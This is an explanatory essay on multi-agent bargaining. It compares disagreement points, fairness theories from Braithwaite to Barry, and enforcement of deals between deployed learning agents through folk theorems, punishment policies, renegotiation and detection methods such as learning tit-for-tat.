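One idea of fairness is that both sides should gain equally. The egalitarian solution usually achieves this from any d, so the idea supports using that solution but doesn't settle which d to use. The agreement (8, 6) gives each player a gain of 5 over the threat point, but over the independent learning payoffs it gives player 1 a gain of 4 and player 2 a gain of 1. Two principals who both calculate correctly could therefore disagree about whether (8, 6) is equal. The egalitarian solution also needs a common unit for measuring gains, and many philosophers regard the choice of that unit as itself a moral judgement.

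The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion of proportional gains also doesn't determine which disagreement point to use. The agreement (9, 5.5) gives each player two thirds of its largest possible gain over the threat point. If gains are measured from (4, 5) instead, player 1 gets 83 per cent of its largest possible gain and player 2 gets only 20 per cent.

A requirement that nobody profit from the power to do harm does distinguish between the baselines. One can test it by removing H from the game and seeing how much player 2's payoff rises.

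| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learning** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Threat point** | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| **Security values** | 2 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Only the independent learning payoffs pass, and even they could fail if player 1 earned slightly more from H than from D. The security values do worst, although using them as the baseline involves no threats.

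Fairness might also require that neither player end up worse off than it would have been without the other. The payoff table has no entry for an absent player, so this test needs more information. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers divide credit within a team by measuring what some of the agents achieve when the rest are frozen or follow a default action. In the example game, the result depends on the default. Player 2 can earn 8 if player 1's default is C, 5 if it is D and 1 if it is H. Player 1 can earn 12 if player 2's default is C and 4 if it is D. If agents share a physical environment, principals could instead run the simulation with only one agent.

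An agreement passes a weaker version of this test if each player gets at least what it would earn when both pursue their own interests, which here is (4, 5). Seven of the nine agreements in the first table pass. The other two, the Nash agreements from the threat point and from the security values, fail because they give player 2 less than 5. The utilitarian agreement also fails.

Putting the players' payoffs on a common scale does not solve the utilitarian rule's problem. If the principals rescale each player's payoffs so that the lowest in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, and then maximise the sum, they still choose (12, 4). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects this way of choosing a compromise for the same reason: it can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise.

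### Braithwaite's two musicians

Philosophers have argued about baselines since the 1950s, mostly over one example. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other's music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs for an evening, with Luke's first.

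| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Each man most wants to play alone. The efficient agreements are those in which exactly one of them plays each evening, so the men bargain over how to divide the evenings. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they failed to agree, which makes the disagreement point d = (0, 1/9). This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew likes silence even less. The encyclopedia calls this asymmetry Matthew's threat advantage. The disagreement point is also the threat point in Nash's sense, because neither man could improve his Nash agreement by threatening to be silent.

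Braithwaite's solution gives both men equal gains over this baseline, measured in a common unit. To set the unit, he assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his defensive policy to his attack policy while the other kept to his defensive policy. With the payoffs above, this makes one of Matthew's units worth 1.2 of Luke's. The gains over the baseline are then equal when Matthew plays on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

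R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* discusses a different baseline, the players' security levels. Luke can guarantee himself 3/8 by playing on a random quarter of the evenings, and Matthew can guarantee himself 1/5 by playing on a random fifth. The table shows the share of evenings Luke would get from each baseline. The last column still uses Braithwaite's common unit.

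| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains in Braithwaite's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play, (0, 1/9)** | 7% | 36% | 40% |
| **Security values, (3/8, 1/5)** | 39% | 45% | 58% |

Luke does better under every rule when the security values are the disagreement point. With Braithwaite's unit, switching to them raises his share from 17 evenings in 43 to about 25 in 43. Under the Nash solution, his share rises from one evening in 14 to more than one in three. In the example game, the security values instead favour player 1, who has the power to harm, so neither disagreement point consistently protects the weaker party.

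Independent learning would be a poor baseline for the musicians, for the same reason as in Bach or Stravinsky. Two simple learners could settle on either man playing alone every evening, which would leave nothing to negotiate.

The musicians also cannot satisfy the requirement that neither be worse off than without the other. Each would play undisturbed every evening if he had no neighbour, but they cannot both do so. An agreement can meet this requirement when the parties benefit from each other's presence, as a buyer and a seller do, but there may be no such agreement when they get in each other's way.

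### Rawls on threat advantage

The political philosopher John Rawls thought Braithwaite had misunderstood fairness, writing in *Justice as Fairness* (1958) that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". Matthew gets more evenings only because he prefers both playing to neither playing, while Luke prefers silence to the noise. If those preferences were reversed, Luke would get more.

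Rawls then changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke, now a violinist, plays at the same time. By Braithwaite's method, it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes.

This second example is a problem for all three baselines, including the threat point. The drummer gets his highest payoff by playing every evening, whatever the violinist does. That payoff is both his security value and what he would earn as an independent learner. Each baseline therefore gives him every evening, though he never has to threaten anyone. Rawls's objection applies to any baseline that takes the parties' preferences and positions as given.

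Rawls instead had the parties choose principles before they knew which disputes would arise. Each principle would bind them in later cases, so nobody could tailor it to a current advantage. He compared the resulting caution to that of someone designing a practice in which "his enemy were to assign him his place".

In the example game, this means choosing a baseline without knowing which role one's agent will have. A principal that expects the worse role, and can compare the two players' payoffs, would judge each agreement by its smaller payoff. The best agreement in the first table is then the Nash agreement with the independent learning payoffs as the disagreement point, since neither player gets less than 6.5. The Nash agreement with the security values as the disagreement point could leave the principal with 4.5.

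A principal that expected either role with equal probability and cared only about the average would instead rank the agreements by their average payoff, which is 6.75 at (7, 6.5), 7.75 at (11, 4.5) and 8 at the utilitarian agreement, (12, 4). Not knowing one's role is therefore not enough to rule out rewarding harm. Rawls excluded this averaging with a separate requirement that everyone gain from an inequality, so that one party's advantage cannot make up for another's loss.

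Rawls later made equal division the benchmark for distributing income and wealth. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he also rejected political power, wealth and natural talent as grounds for a larger share (passage reproduced in Otsuka, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, 2025). If the players' payoffs are comparable, the closest equivalent to this benchmark in the example game is a baseline with d1 = d2. The egalitarian agreement is (6.67, 6.67) from any such baseline that leaves room for both players to gain.

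This extension has limits. Rawls was writing about the rules of social institutions, although in the 1958 paper he allowed the "persons" who accept them to be nations or business firms. He also assumed the parties are roughly equal in power, so that none can normally dominate the others. Two companies whose agents differ greatly in ability would not meet that condition.

### Gauthier and Barry on the starting position

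In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) kept the idea of morality as a bargain but restricted where the bargain could start. He rejected two baselines that closely match those in the example game. The economist James Buchanan's baseline is the outcome when people do not cooperate, which corresponds to (4, 5). John Harsanyi's is the threat point, (3, 1). Gauthier thought both could include gains that one party made by taking advantage of the other.

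Gauthier's condition, known as the proviso, forbids people from improving their own position by worsening someone else's. It adapts John Locke's requirement that those who take resources from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso establishes rights over one's person and property, and these rights determine what each party brings to the bargain.

Player 1 clearly violates the proviso if it uses H to get a better deal. Whether D also violates it depends on what the players would earn alone. Suppose player 1 would earn 3 alone and player 2 would earn 6. When both play D, they get 4 and 5, so player 1 is one unit better off than it would be alone and player 2 is one unit worse off. On this reading, the baseline should be (3, 6).

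Gauthier's preferred bargaining rule, maximin proportionate gain, matches Kalai-Smorodinsky when there are two players. With (3, 6) as the disagreement point, it gives payoffs of about (5.92, 7.02), and player 1 would have to cooperate in every round while player 2 could occasionally defect. With the independent learning payoffs as the disagreement point, it gives (7.27, 6.36).

According to Torek (1994), Gauthier defended the proviso partly by arguing that it is rational to comply with a bargain only if its starting position is not coercive. Gauthier also argued that without the proviso, cooperation tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, history and differences in technology.

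Koons (1994) criticised Gauthier's baseline by treating the definition of fairness as a coordination problem, where people need a common standard and several standards may work if everyone expects the others to use them. That makes it harder to show that one baseline is uniquely rational. It would also mean that principals might do better with a less attractive baseline if the other side is more likely to choose it.

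In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry returned to the musicians and devoted a section to what is wrong with threat advantage. Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* explains that Barry also objected to bargaining from an unequal starting point, arguing that it preserves the inequality and makes it look just. Pelligra gives the example of a worker who agrees to compulsory overtime because refusing might mean losing the job. Both sides benefit from the agreement, but mainly because the alternative is so much worse for the worker.

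Barry concluded that a theory that accepts such starting points can at best describe what people will agree to. He considered a principle just if well-informed people on an equal footing could not reasonably reject it. This test rules out a baseline that one side would accept only because that side is weak, but it does not determine d.

Barry also considered solutions that do not depend on a baseline, including one based on resources instead of utility. For the musicians, the obvious resource to share is time, and an equal division would give each man half the evenings. The example game has no such obvious resource. Player 1 could defect in half the rounds, which gives (9, 5.5), or both players could be required to cooperate equally often, which could mean (6, 7). These happen to be, respectively, the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement from the threat point and the egalitarian agreement from the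 independent learning payoffs. Without a baseline, the players could still disagree about what should count as an equal share.

### Whether the stronger side would accept

The usual reply to Rawls and Barry is that a party with bargaining power has no reason to accept a rule that ignores that power. A principal whose agent can use H might refuse the Nash agreement from the independent learning payoffs, (7, 6.5), because it expects 10.5 from making a threat. If its agent refuses, calling the rule fair does not help player 2.

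The reply is strongest when the threat is likely to work. Suppose player 1 commits to H and demands 10.5. It gets 10.5 if player 2 gives in and 3 if player 2 refuses, so accepting 7 is better unless player 2 gives in with probability above 8/15, or about 53 per cent. Bargaining power that depends on an uncertain threat may therefore be worth less than a fair offer.

Player 1 also gains from the fair offer of (7, 6.5), which gives it three units more than its security value, so the agreement is individually rational for both players from any of the three baselines. Player 1's principal can argue for a larger share, but it can't claim that the deal leaves it worse off than no deal. Whether the agents would keep to the agreement is a separate question.

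Garrido-Merchán uses a market for gloves to illustrate the gap between what a party contributes and what it can insist on. Two agents each have a left glove and a third has a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution over every order in which the three could arrive, assigns 1/6 to each left-glove holder and 2/3 to the right-glove holder. But the only division that no group could improve on by leaving gives the right-glove holder everything, because the two left-glove holders can replace each other.

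Rawls accepted that game theory can describe how self-interested parties behave, but denied that this behaviour defines fairness. On that view, a principal can predict (10.5, 4.75) and still consider it unfair. The prediction matters for choosing a rule both sides will sign, but it does not show that player 2 deserves 4.75.

### Unequal agents and symmetric rules

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all symmetric, but symmetry guarantees equal payoffs only if the disagreement payoffs are equal, so these solutions can give a stronger agent more. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units however they like. If the disagreement point d is (2, 2), all three solutions give each agent 5. If the first agent is more capable and d is (4, 1), the agents can make the same joint agreements as before, but all three solutions give the first agent 6.5 and the second 3.5.

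Capability can affect both of Clifton's candidates for the disagreement point, d. An agent with more computing power might find a better defence, which raises the payoff it can guarantee itself, or a more damaging attack, which lowers the other agent's. It might also learn faster, and in Bach or Stravinsky a difference in learning rates was enough to determine which player got its preferred outcome. If the principals allow threats, a more capable agent may have more available.

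In the example game, if only a more capable agent could carry out H, that capability would raise player 1's Nash payoff from 7 to 10.5 with the threat point as the baseline, or to 11 with the security values. Player 1 never plays H under the agreement, so the capability would produce nothing of value for either side.

Clifton asks how agents of unequal ability should interact when they can inspect each other's workings. In one example, a model-free agent, which learns only from the rewards it receives, faces an agent with an accurate model of the world. The agent with the model could work out the effect of a harmful action without trying it. The model-free agent might not discover that action during training, so its principal could overestimate what it would earn without a deal.

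Principals could try to keep differences in their agents' learning ability out of the disagreement point d by estimating both independent learning payoffs with the same algorithm and computing power. This would be closer to Rawls's equal starting position than to a forecast, because the principals would still deploy unequal agents. The principal with the stronger agent would need a reason to give up its advantage.

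## Which agreements the agents can enforce

A principal can sign an agreement and then deploy an agent that breaks it. If no outside authority enforces the deal, an agent will keep to it only if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. That loss depends on the other agent's punishment policy. The disagreement point d helps determine which deal the principals choose, but it need not match what an agent gets after breaking that deal.

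### The folk theorem

By the folk theorem for average payoffs, if two players repeat a game forever and care only about their long-run averages, any feasible payoff profile that gives both at least their minimax values can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. The players follow a sequence of joint actions that produces the profile, and if one deviates, the other switches permanently to its attack policy. The deviator's early gain has no effect on its long-run average, which can't exceed its minimax value. FolkEgal's final step relies on this argument.

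In the example game, player 2 can hold player 1 to a minimax value of 4 by playing D, and player 1 can hold player 2 to a minimax value of 1 by playing H. Every deal compared in the previous section gives player 1 at least 6 and player 2 at least 4, so these punishments can support all of them, including the utilitarian deal (12, 4).

The result changes if breaking the deal only returns both agents to independent learning, with payoffs of (4, 5). Player 2 then rejects any deal worth less than 5 to it, since it could sign, break the deal and earn 5. This rules out the utilitarian deal and the Nash deals from the security values, (11, 4.5), and from the threat point, (10.5, 4.75). These two Nash deals hold only if player 1 can still use H after signing. Principals who bargain from security values but program their agents to respond to a breach with ordinary learning may therefore choose a deal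 that their agents cannot enforce. Principals can instead bargain from (4, 5), agree on (7, 6.5) and enforce that deal with H as the punishment.

### How patient the players must be

When players discount future rewards, the early gain from breaking a deal matters again. Let M be the gain in the round when a player breaks the deal and m its loss in each later round. The player keeps to the deal if (1 − γ)M ≤ γm, which means

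γ ≥ M/(M + m).

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, derive this threshold for punishments that last forever. In the example game, it gives these results:

- **Player 2 at (D, C)** gains 1 by defecting. Permanent H then costs it 3 per round, so it keeps to the deal if γ is at least 1/4. If the punishment is a return to (D, D), player 2 earns 5 instead of 4 forever, so no value of γ is high enough.
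- **Player 1 at (D, C)** already gets its highest payoff and has no reason to deviate.
- **Player 1 at (C, C)** needs γ of at least 3/4, the same threshold as for learners that remember the previous round. The type of punishment makes no difference, because player 2 plays D either way.
- **Player 2 at (C, C)** gains 1 by defecting and then loses 6 per round under permanent H, so its threshold is 1/7. Under a return to (D, D), it is 1/3, as for those learners.

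Most of the deals mix these two outcomes. If a public random draw selects the outcome in each round, a mixed deal worth (u1, u2) requires γ to be at least 6/(u1 + 2) for player 1. For player 2, the threshold is 1/u2 under permanent H and 1/(u2 − 4) under a return to (D, D), provided u2 is above 5.

| Deal | Player 1's threshold | Player 2's threshold, permanent H | Player 2's threshold, return to (D, D) |
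|---|---|---|---|
| **(6, 7)** | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| **(7, 6.5)** | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| **(8, 6)** | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| **(9, 5.5)** | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| **(10.5, 4.75)** | 0.48 | 0.21 | never |
| **(11, 4.5)** | 0.46 | 0.22 | never |
| **(12, 4)** | none | 0.25 | never |

With permanent H as the punishment, the most unequal deals require the least patience, because player 1 is more tempted to cheat than player 2 and a larger share gives it more to lose. At γ = 0.5, only the last three of the seven deals hold, so impatient players might be able to enforce only the deals that reward player 1 for its power to do harm. With a return to (D, D) as the punishment, none of the seven deals holds at γ = 0.5.

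Stochastic games have a folk theorem too, but Murray and Gordon consider it too weak for practical planning in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*. It covers only discount factors so close to 1 that the players don't care which state a deviation leaves them in. At lower discount factors, an agent might break a deal to reach a state where the other agent can no longer punish it much.

### Whether player 1 would carry out the punishment

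Player 2's punishment is credible because D is its best response when player 1 also plays D. Player 1's punishment, playing H permanently, is not credible, for the same reason as its threat to play H when talks fail. Player 1 would lose a point in every round and gain nothing in return, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

A temporary punishment can solve this problem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that sufficiently patient players in any two-player game can support individually rational payoffs with credible punishments.

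One round of punishment is enough to enforce the deal (12, 4). If player 2 defects, the players play (H, D) in the next round and then return to the deal. If either player deviates from the punishment, both players repeat it.

Player 2 gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so it keeps to the deal if γ is at least 1/3. If player 1 plays D during the punishment round, it gains 1 but must then spend another round at H, earning 3 instead of 12. That loss of 9 outweighs the gain if γ is at least 1/9, so player 1 is willing to use H to restore the profitable deal. The threat is now credible, although player 2 must be slightly more patient than under permanent H, with γ at least 1/3 instead of 1/4.

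When players care only about long-run averages, a punishment of any finite length does not lower the punisher's payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin noted in a later paper that players then don't need to be deterred from skipping a punishment. They also described a complication for discounting players. If the punishment requires random actions, the other player cannot always tell whether the punisher is following it. This complication does not arise in the example game because H and D are both single actions.

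With three or more players, punishers might need a reward that the deviator does not share. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, points out that this is impossible if a punisher and the deviator have identical payoffs. Two agents deployed by the same principal might have identical payoffs.

### Renegotiating after a breach

Even a credible punishment can fail if the players can talk. After player 2 breaks the deal (12, 4), the punishment round would give the players (3, 1), so both would do better to skip it and return to the deal. If they always did so, player 2 could defect without being punished.

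Some game theorists responded by ruling out any agreement whose punishments both players would want to abandon. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, object that this approach leaves out the renegotiation itself. In their model, players can pay each other, and they bargain at the start of every round. If they fail to agree, they do what their most recent agreement prescribed for that case. Their behaviour may depend on who broke an earlier promise, but not on who made the last offer or what it was.

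Under this approach, the players abandon the punishment, but it is the disagreement point for the new talks, so a player that broke the deal bargains from a worse position. Miller and Watson (2013) concluded in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* that the best play under agreement generally requires inefficient play under disagreement.

In the example game with side payments, the largest total is 16. If player 2 was the last to cheat, the players prescribe (H, D) if talks fail, so talks start from (3, 1). With equal bargaining power, they split the surplus of 12 equally and get (9, 7), which is the coco value. If player 1 was the last to cheat, they prescribe (D, D), so talks start from (4, 5) and lead to (7.5, 8.5), which is the equal split over the independent learning payoffs.

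If nobody cheats, a fair coin decides which of the two starting points applies next, so player 2 expects an average payoff of 7.75. Cheating at (D, C) gives player 2 one extra unit immediately but lowers its expected future average to 7, so it keeps to the deal if γ is at least 4/7.

Player 1 also has a reason to play H if the talks fail. Playing D would earn it one more unit in that round, but the next talks would start from (4, 5), and its future average payoff would fall from 9 to 7.5. It prefers H if γ is at least 2/5. The prospect of worse terms in the next talks is enough to make player 1 carry out this threat, which required an umpire in Nash's model.

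This method also depends on bargaining power. A supplement to Miller and Watson's 2013 paper gives a test based on the payoffs when each player in turn faces its harshest punishment. In the example game, these payoffs are (4, 5) and (3, 1), and the game passes if player 1 gets more than a fifth of any surplus. If player 2 took more than four fifths, it would do better starting from its intended punishment, (3, 1), than from (4, 5), because the larger surplus would more than make up for the worse starting point.

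Some agreements that the folk theorem supports do not survive renegotiation. An early draft of Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets x, and the other gets −r. With equal bargaining power, even very patient players cooperate only if x is greater than r. If x is 1.5 and r is 2, for example, they defect forever, although the folk theorem allows mutual cooperation. Principals whose agents can renegotiate after deployment therefore cannot assume that patience alone makes a deal enforceable.

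### Computing enforceable agreements

Murray and Gordon's planning method for stochastic games separates the disagreement policy from the punishment policies. The agents agree in advance on a disagreement policy, which they follow if negotiations fail. This policy must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For each player p, they also choose an equilibrium that is bad for p, to use if p breaks the agreement. If they know no other equilibrium, they can use the disagreement policy as the punishment.

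The method checks whether each player would follow a recommended joint action a in state s. Let V_p^pun(s′) be what player p expects from state s′ onwards once the punishment begins. The value of deviating is

V_p^dev(s, a) = max over a′ of [R_p(s, a′) + γ · E V_p^pun(s′)],

where a′ replaces only player p's part of the joint action, R_p is its immediate reward and E is the average over possible next states. The algorithm starts with a set of payoffs that is too large and repeatedly removes any plan that promises a player less than this value.

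In the example game with γ = 0.5, a plan to play (D, C) in every round gives player 2 an average of 4. If the only equilibrium the players know is (D, D), player 2 can average 5 by deviating, so the algorithm rejects the plan. If they also know the equilibrium with one round of H, the punishment and the return to the plan give player 2 an average of 2.5. Deviating is then worth 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 2.5 = 3.75, which is less than 4, so the algorithm accepts the plan. The disagreement point can be (4, 5) in both cases.

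Murray and Gordon tested the method on a two-wheeled robot whose wheels belonged to different players. Each player wanted the robot to visit its own list of landmarks, and either could stop the robot by holding its wheel still. "Always stop" served as both the disagreement policy and the punishment. With little computation, the players found two selfish routes and chose between them at random, but with more computation they found a cooperative route. When only one player had limited computation, the other could shift the deal in its own favour by revealing only some of the equilibria it had found.

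*Solving Stochastic Games*, by Mac Dermed and Isbell, generalises this work with a solver that takes separate functions for the type of equilibrium, the punishment and the bargaining solution. Principals can therefore change the punishment without changing the rule that selects the deal. For each state, the solver computes a set of achievable payoff profiles instead of a single value per player. The agents need to remember only whether someone has defected and, if so, who.

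The solver approximates these sets to keep the computation manageable. If it stops once no set shrinks by more than ε in a step, no player can gain more than ε/(1 − γ) by deviating. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, a setting used in the tests, this limit is 0.2 in total discounted reward. At γ = 0.99 the same ε raises the limit to 2, so the solver needs a smaller ε when agents are patient.

Mac Dermed and Isbell's implementation punishes defectors as harshly as possible, "even at one's own expense". It therefore assumes that player 1 will play H, although the solver can also accept more credible punishments. The calculation is practical only up to about 15 joint actions per state, which limits it to four agents.

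### Learning algorithms as strategies

These methods require a model of the game. Agents that learn after deployment may not have one, and their policies keep changing, so their principals need to know whether the learning algorithms are stable choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a pair of algorithms a learning equilibrium if neither agent could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm. The condition must hold for every game in a given class, because the agents do not know at the start which game they are playing.

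In one construction for repeated matrix games, the players first try every joint action once, then compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting payoff table and play it. If one player departs from this plan, the other has to punish that player, possibly before learning all the payoffs.

The punisher starts by assuming that every joint action it has not yet seen gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff. It plays the policy that would hurt the deviator most if this were true. Each time the players reach a new joint action, the punisher replaces its assumption with the actual payoff. The example game has only six joint actions, so this happens at most six times. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that punishment takes effect in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and the required accuracy.

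The method requires each player to see the other's actions and payoffs. If payoffs are private, a learning equilibrium may not exist, as Brafman and Tennenholtz show with two games that look identical to player 1. The only equilibrium gives payoffs of (1, 500) in the first game and (6, 9) in the second. In the second game, player 2 can act as if they were playing the first. The payoffs then become (1, 10), so player 2 gains one and player 1 loses five. Player 1 cannot punish this behaviour because it would be honest play in the first game.

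Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, extend learning equilibria to symmetric stochastic games with finite punishments. Let V^c be a player's payoff from cooperating, V^d its payoff from defecting once and V^r its payoff while the others retaliate. A sufficient number of retaliations is

K = (V^d − V^c)/(V^c − V^r), rounded up.

For (C, C) in the example game, the formula gives (12 − 6)/(6 − 4) = 3 rounds of punishment for player 1. If player 1 defects once and is then punished for three rounds, it averages (12 + 3 · 4)/4 = 6 per round, the same as from cooperating. One round of H is enough for player 2. In practice, Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more retaliation made their algorithm noticeably more robust against selfish learners.

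Finite punishments also let a selfish learner discover that it gets more reward by cooperating. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a Q-learner facing two of Jacq and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate and received a third of the cake, as they did. In the two-player tests, Q-learning and another selfish method did no better against the algorithm than a copy of the algorithm did. The agents shared their exploration schedule, so they never mistook each other's exploratory moves for defection. Principals who deploy agents separately may not be able to arrange a shared schedule.

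### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché addressed the detection problem with learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT). An L-TFT agent sees the other agent's actions and rewards but not its policy. A single odd action may be deliberate cheating or exploration by a cooperative learner, so the agent compares two statistical models of the other agent's recent behaviour.

In the first model, the other agent is learning to maximise the sum of both rewards and explores at an unknown rate, which L-TFT estimates. The second is a flexible neural network that can fit almost any behaviour. L-TFT repeatedly resamples its records of how well each model predicted the other agent's actions. If the flexible model predicts better in at least a fraction q of the resamples, L-TFT concludes that the other agent has defected. A higher q requires stronger evidence. L-TFT averages this test over several episodes to make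 it more stable.

After detecting a defection, L-TFT switches to its punishment policy for one episode. It also announces that it is punishing, so that another L-TFT agent does not treat the punishment as a new defection. In the example game, player 1 would play H under a punishment policy that minimises player 2's reward.

Both test games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, ran in episodes of 20 steps. In the Coin Game, each player earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter, which simulates L-TFT's test and acts selfishly only when it expects to escape detection. With q = 0.95, L-TFT eventually reached the cooperative payoffs against the exploiter in both games. It also punished an ordinary selfish learner, but doing so left it with low payoffs.

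The choice of q matters more over short periods. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. L-TFT's payoff is listed first. The exploiter expects a test with q = 0.95.

| L-TFT's setting | Against L-TFT with the same setting | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
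| **q = 0.75** | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| **q = 0.95** | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The most sensitive test does best against the exploiter, which underestimates it, but worst against a cooperative partner, probably because it raises more false alarms. The reverse is true of the most cautious test. The equilibrium over all the choices Clifton and Riché tested involves randomising between q = 0.55 and q = 0.95. Over longer periods, every pairing they tested converged to mutual cooperation.

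### Why false alarms make permanent punishment dangerous

Small errors in the learned values can cause false alarms. In the Coin Game, several routes to a coin may be equally short, but these errors can make one of them look much more likely than the rest. A cooperative agent that takes another route then appears to be defecting. Clifton and Riché reduced this problem by treating actions with nearly equal estimated values as equivalent.

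The harm from such mistakes depends on how long the punishment lasts. Suppose the players of the example game have agreed on (C, C), and player 1's test wrongly detects cheating by player 2 in one round out of a hundred. If player 1 responds by playing H forever (grim punishment), cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average and the long-run payoffs are (3, 1), although nobody has cheated. If player 1 plays H for one round and then resumes cooperation, the payoffs average about (5.97, 6.94).

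Tests that miss some defections require longer punishments. Three rounds of punishment are enough to keep player 1 at (C, C) if player 2 always notices a defection, but player 2 needs six rounds if it notices only half the time. Longer punishments make each false alarm more harmful, so principals benefit from better detection even if they expect no cheating.

### Learning without seeing the other agents

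Some learning rules do not rely on detection. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) study completely uncoupled rules, under which each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. An existing rule of this type leads players to the largest total payoff in a broad class of games. Under it, each player normally repeats a baseline action, occasionally experiments, and starts choosing at random if its payoff changes. The player is more likely to settle on a new action that yields a high payoff.

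This works only if every agent follows the rule. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If only one player defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. If player 1 has a fault and always cooperates, player 2's rule leads it to defect, because it gets more by defecting and can't tell from its own payoffs that player 1 is harmed.

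They also prove that no completely uncoupled rule can both lead to the largest total payoff in every game of this class and leave players with no reason to switch to another rule. In the proof, player 1 deviates by following the same rule but feeding it distorted payoffs, replacing 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9. The apparent total is now largest when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while player 2's falls to 0, below the 0.2 it could guarantee itself by defecting.

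Player 2 cannot punish this deviation because it observes the same payoffs it would if player 1 really had the distorted preferences. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination might make such rules more robust. Their result does not cover L-TFT, which observes the other agent's actions and rewards, but L-TFT also depends on those rewards being genuine.

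## When agents assume different disagreement points

Suppose both principals in the example game tell their agents to demand the Nash agreement and accept nothing less. Player 1's principal uses the security values, (4, 1), as the disagreement point, so its agent demands 11. Player 2's principal uses the independent learning payoffs, (4, 5), so its agent demands 6.5. If player 1 gets 11, the frontier leaves only 4.5 for player 2. No agreement satisfies both demands, so the talks fail.

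If the agents then pursue their own interests, they get (4, 5), and player 1 earns three units less than player 2 was willing to give it. The result could be worse if the principals deploy their agents without talks. Player 1 would cooperate in a sixth of the rounds, but player 2 would expect it to cooperate in five sixths. Player 2 might interpret this as cheating and switch to D. Player 1 might then interpret D as cheating and switch to H. They would end up with (3, 1), even though each had followed its own version of the Nash agreement.

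Agents can assume different disagreement points and still make compatible demands. If the principals swapped baselines, player 1 would demand 7 and player 2 would demand 4.5, leaving a surplus they could share. The talks fail when each principal's baseline favours its own side, even if the baselines differ only slightly. On the long segment of the frontier, if player 1's figure for d2 is ε lower than player 2's, player 1 demands ε more than player 2 will leave it.

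### Principles, estimates and private fallbacks

Principals can disagree about d even if they agree on all the facts. In the case above, both may accept that player 1 can use H and that self-interested learners would settle on (D, D), but disagree on whether d should measure what an agent can guarantee itself or what it would probably earn. Better simulations cannot settle this disagreement because it is one of principle. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, calling it "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

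Principals who agree on how to define the disagreement point may still estimate it differently. If player 1's principal leaves exploration on when it simulates independent learning, it estimates (4.28, 4.92) instead of (4, 5). Its agent then demands 7.22, which is more than the 7 left by player 2's demand of 6.5. The principals can fix this by sharing their code and settings.

Estimates are harder to reconcile when the game has several equilibria. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1's principal might expect the equilibrium worth (4, 1) and player 2's principal the one worth (2, 2). A deal acceptable to both would have to give player 1 at least 4 and player 2 at least 2, which is impossible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same problem in the game of chicken, where each driver may expect the other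 to swerve.

A principal may also lie about its disagreement point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a driver, whatever it really believes, might claim to expect the other to swerve, because the claim implies that it will drive straight. Lying about a fallback outside the game, such as an offer from another partner, is even easier because the other side cannot simulate it. Under the Nash solution, overstating d2 helps player 2 as much as really raising it would, provided player 1's principal believes the claim. If both principals exaggerate, they may miss a deal that would have helped them both.

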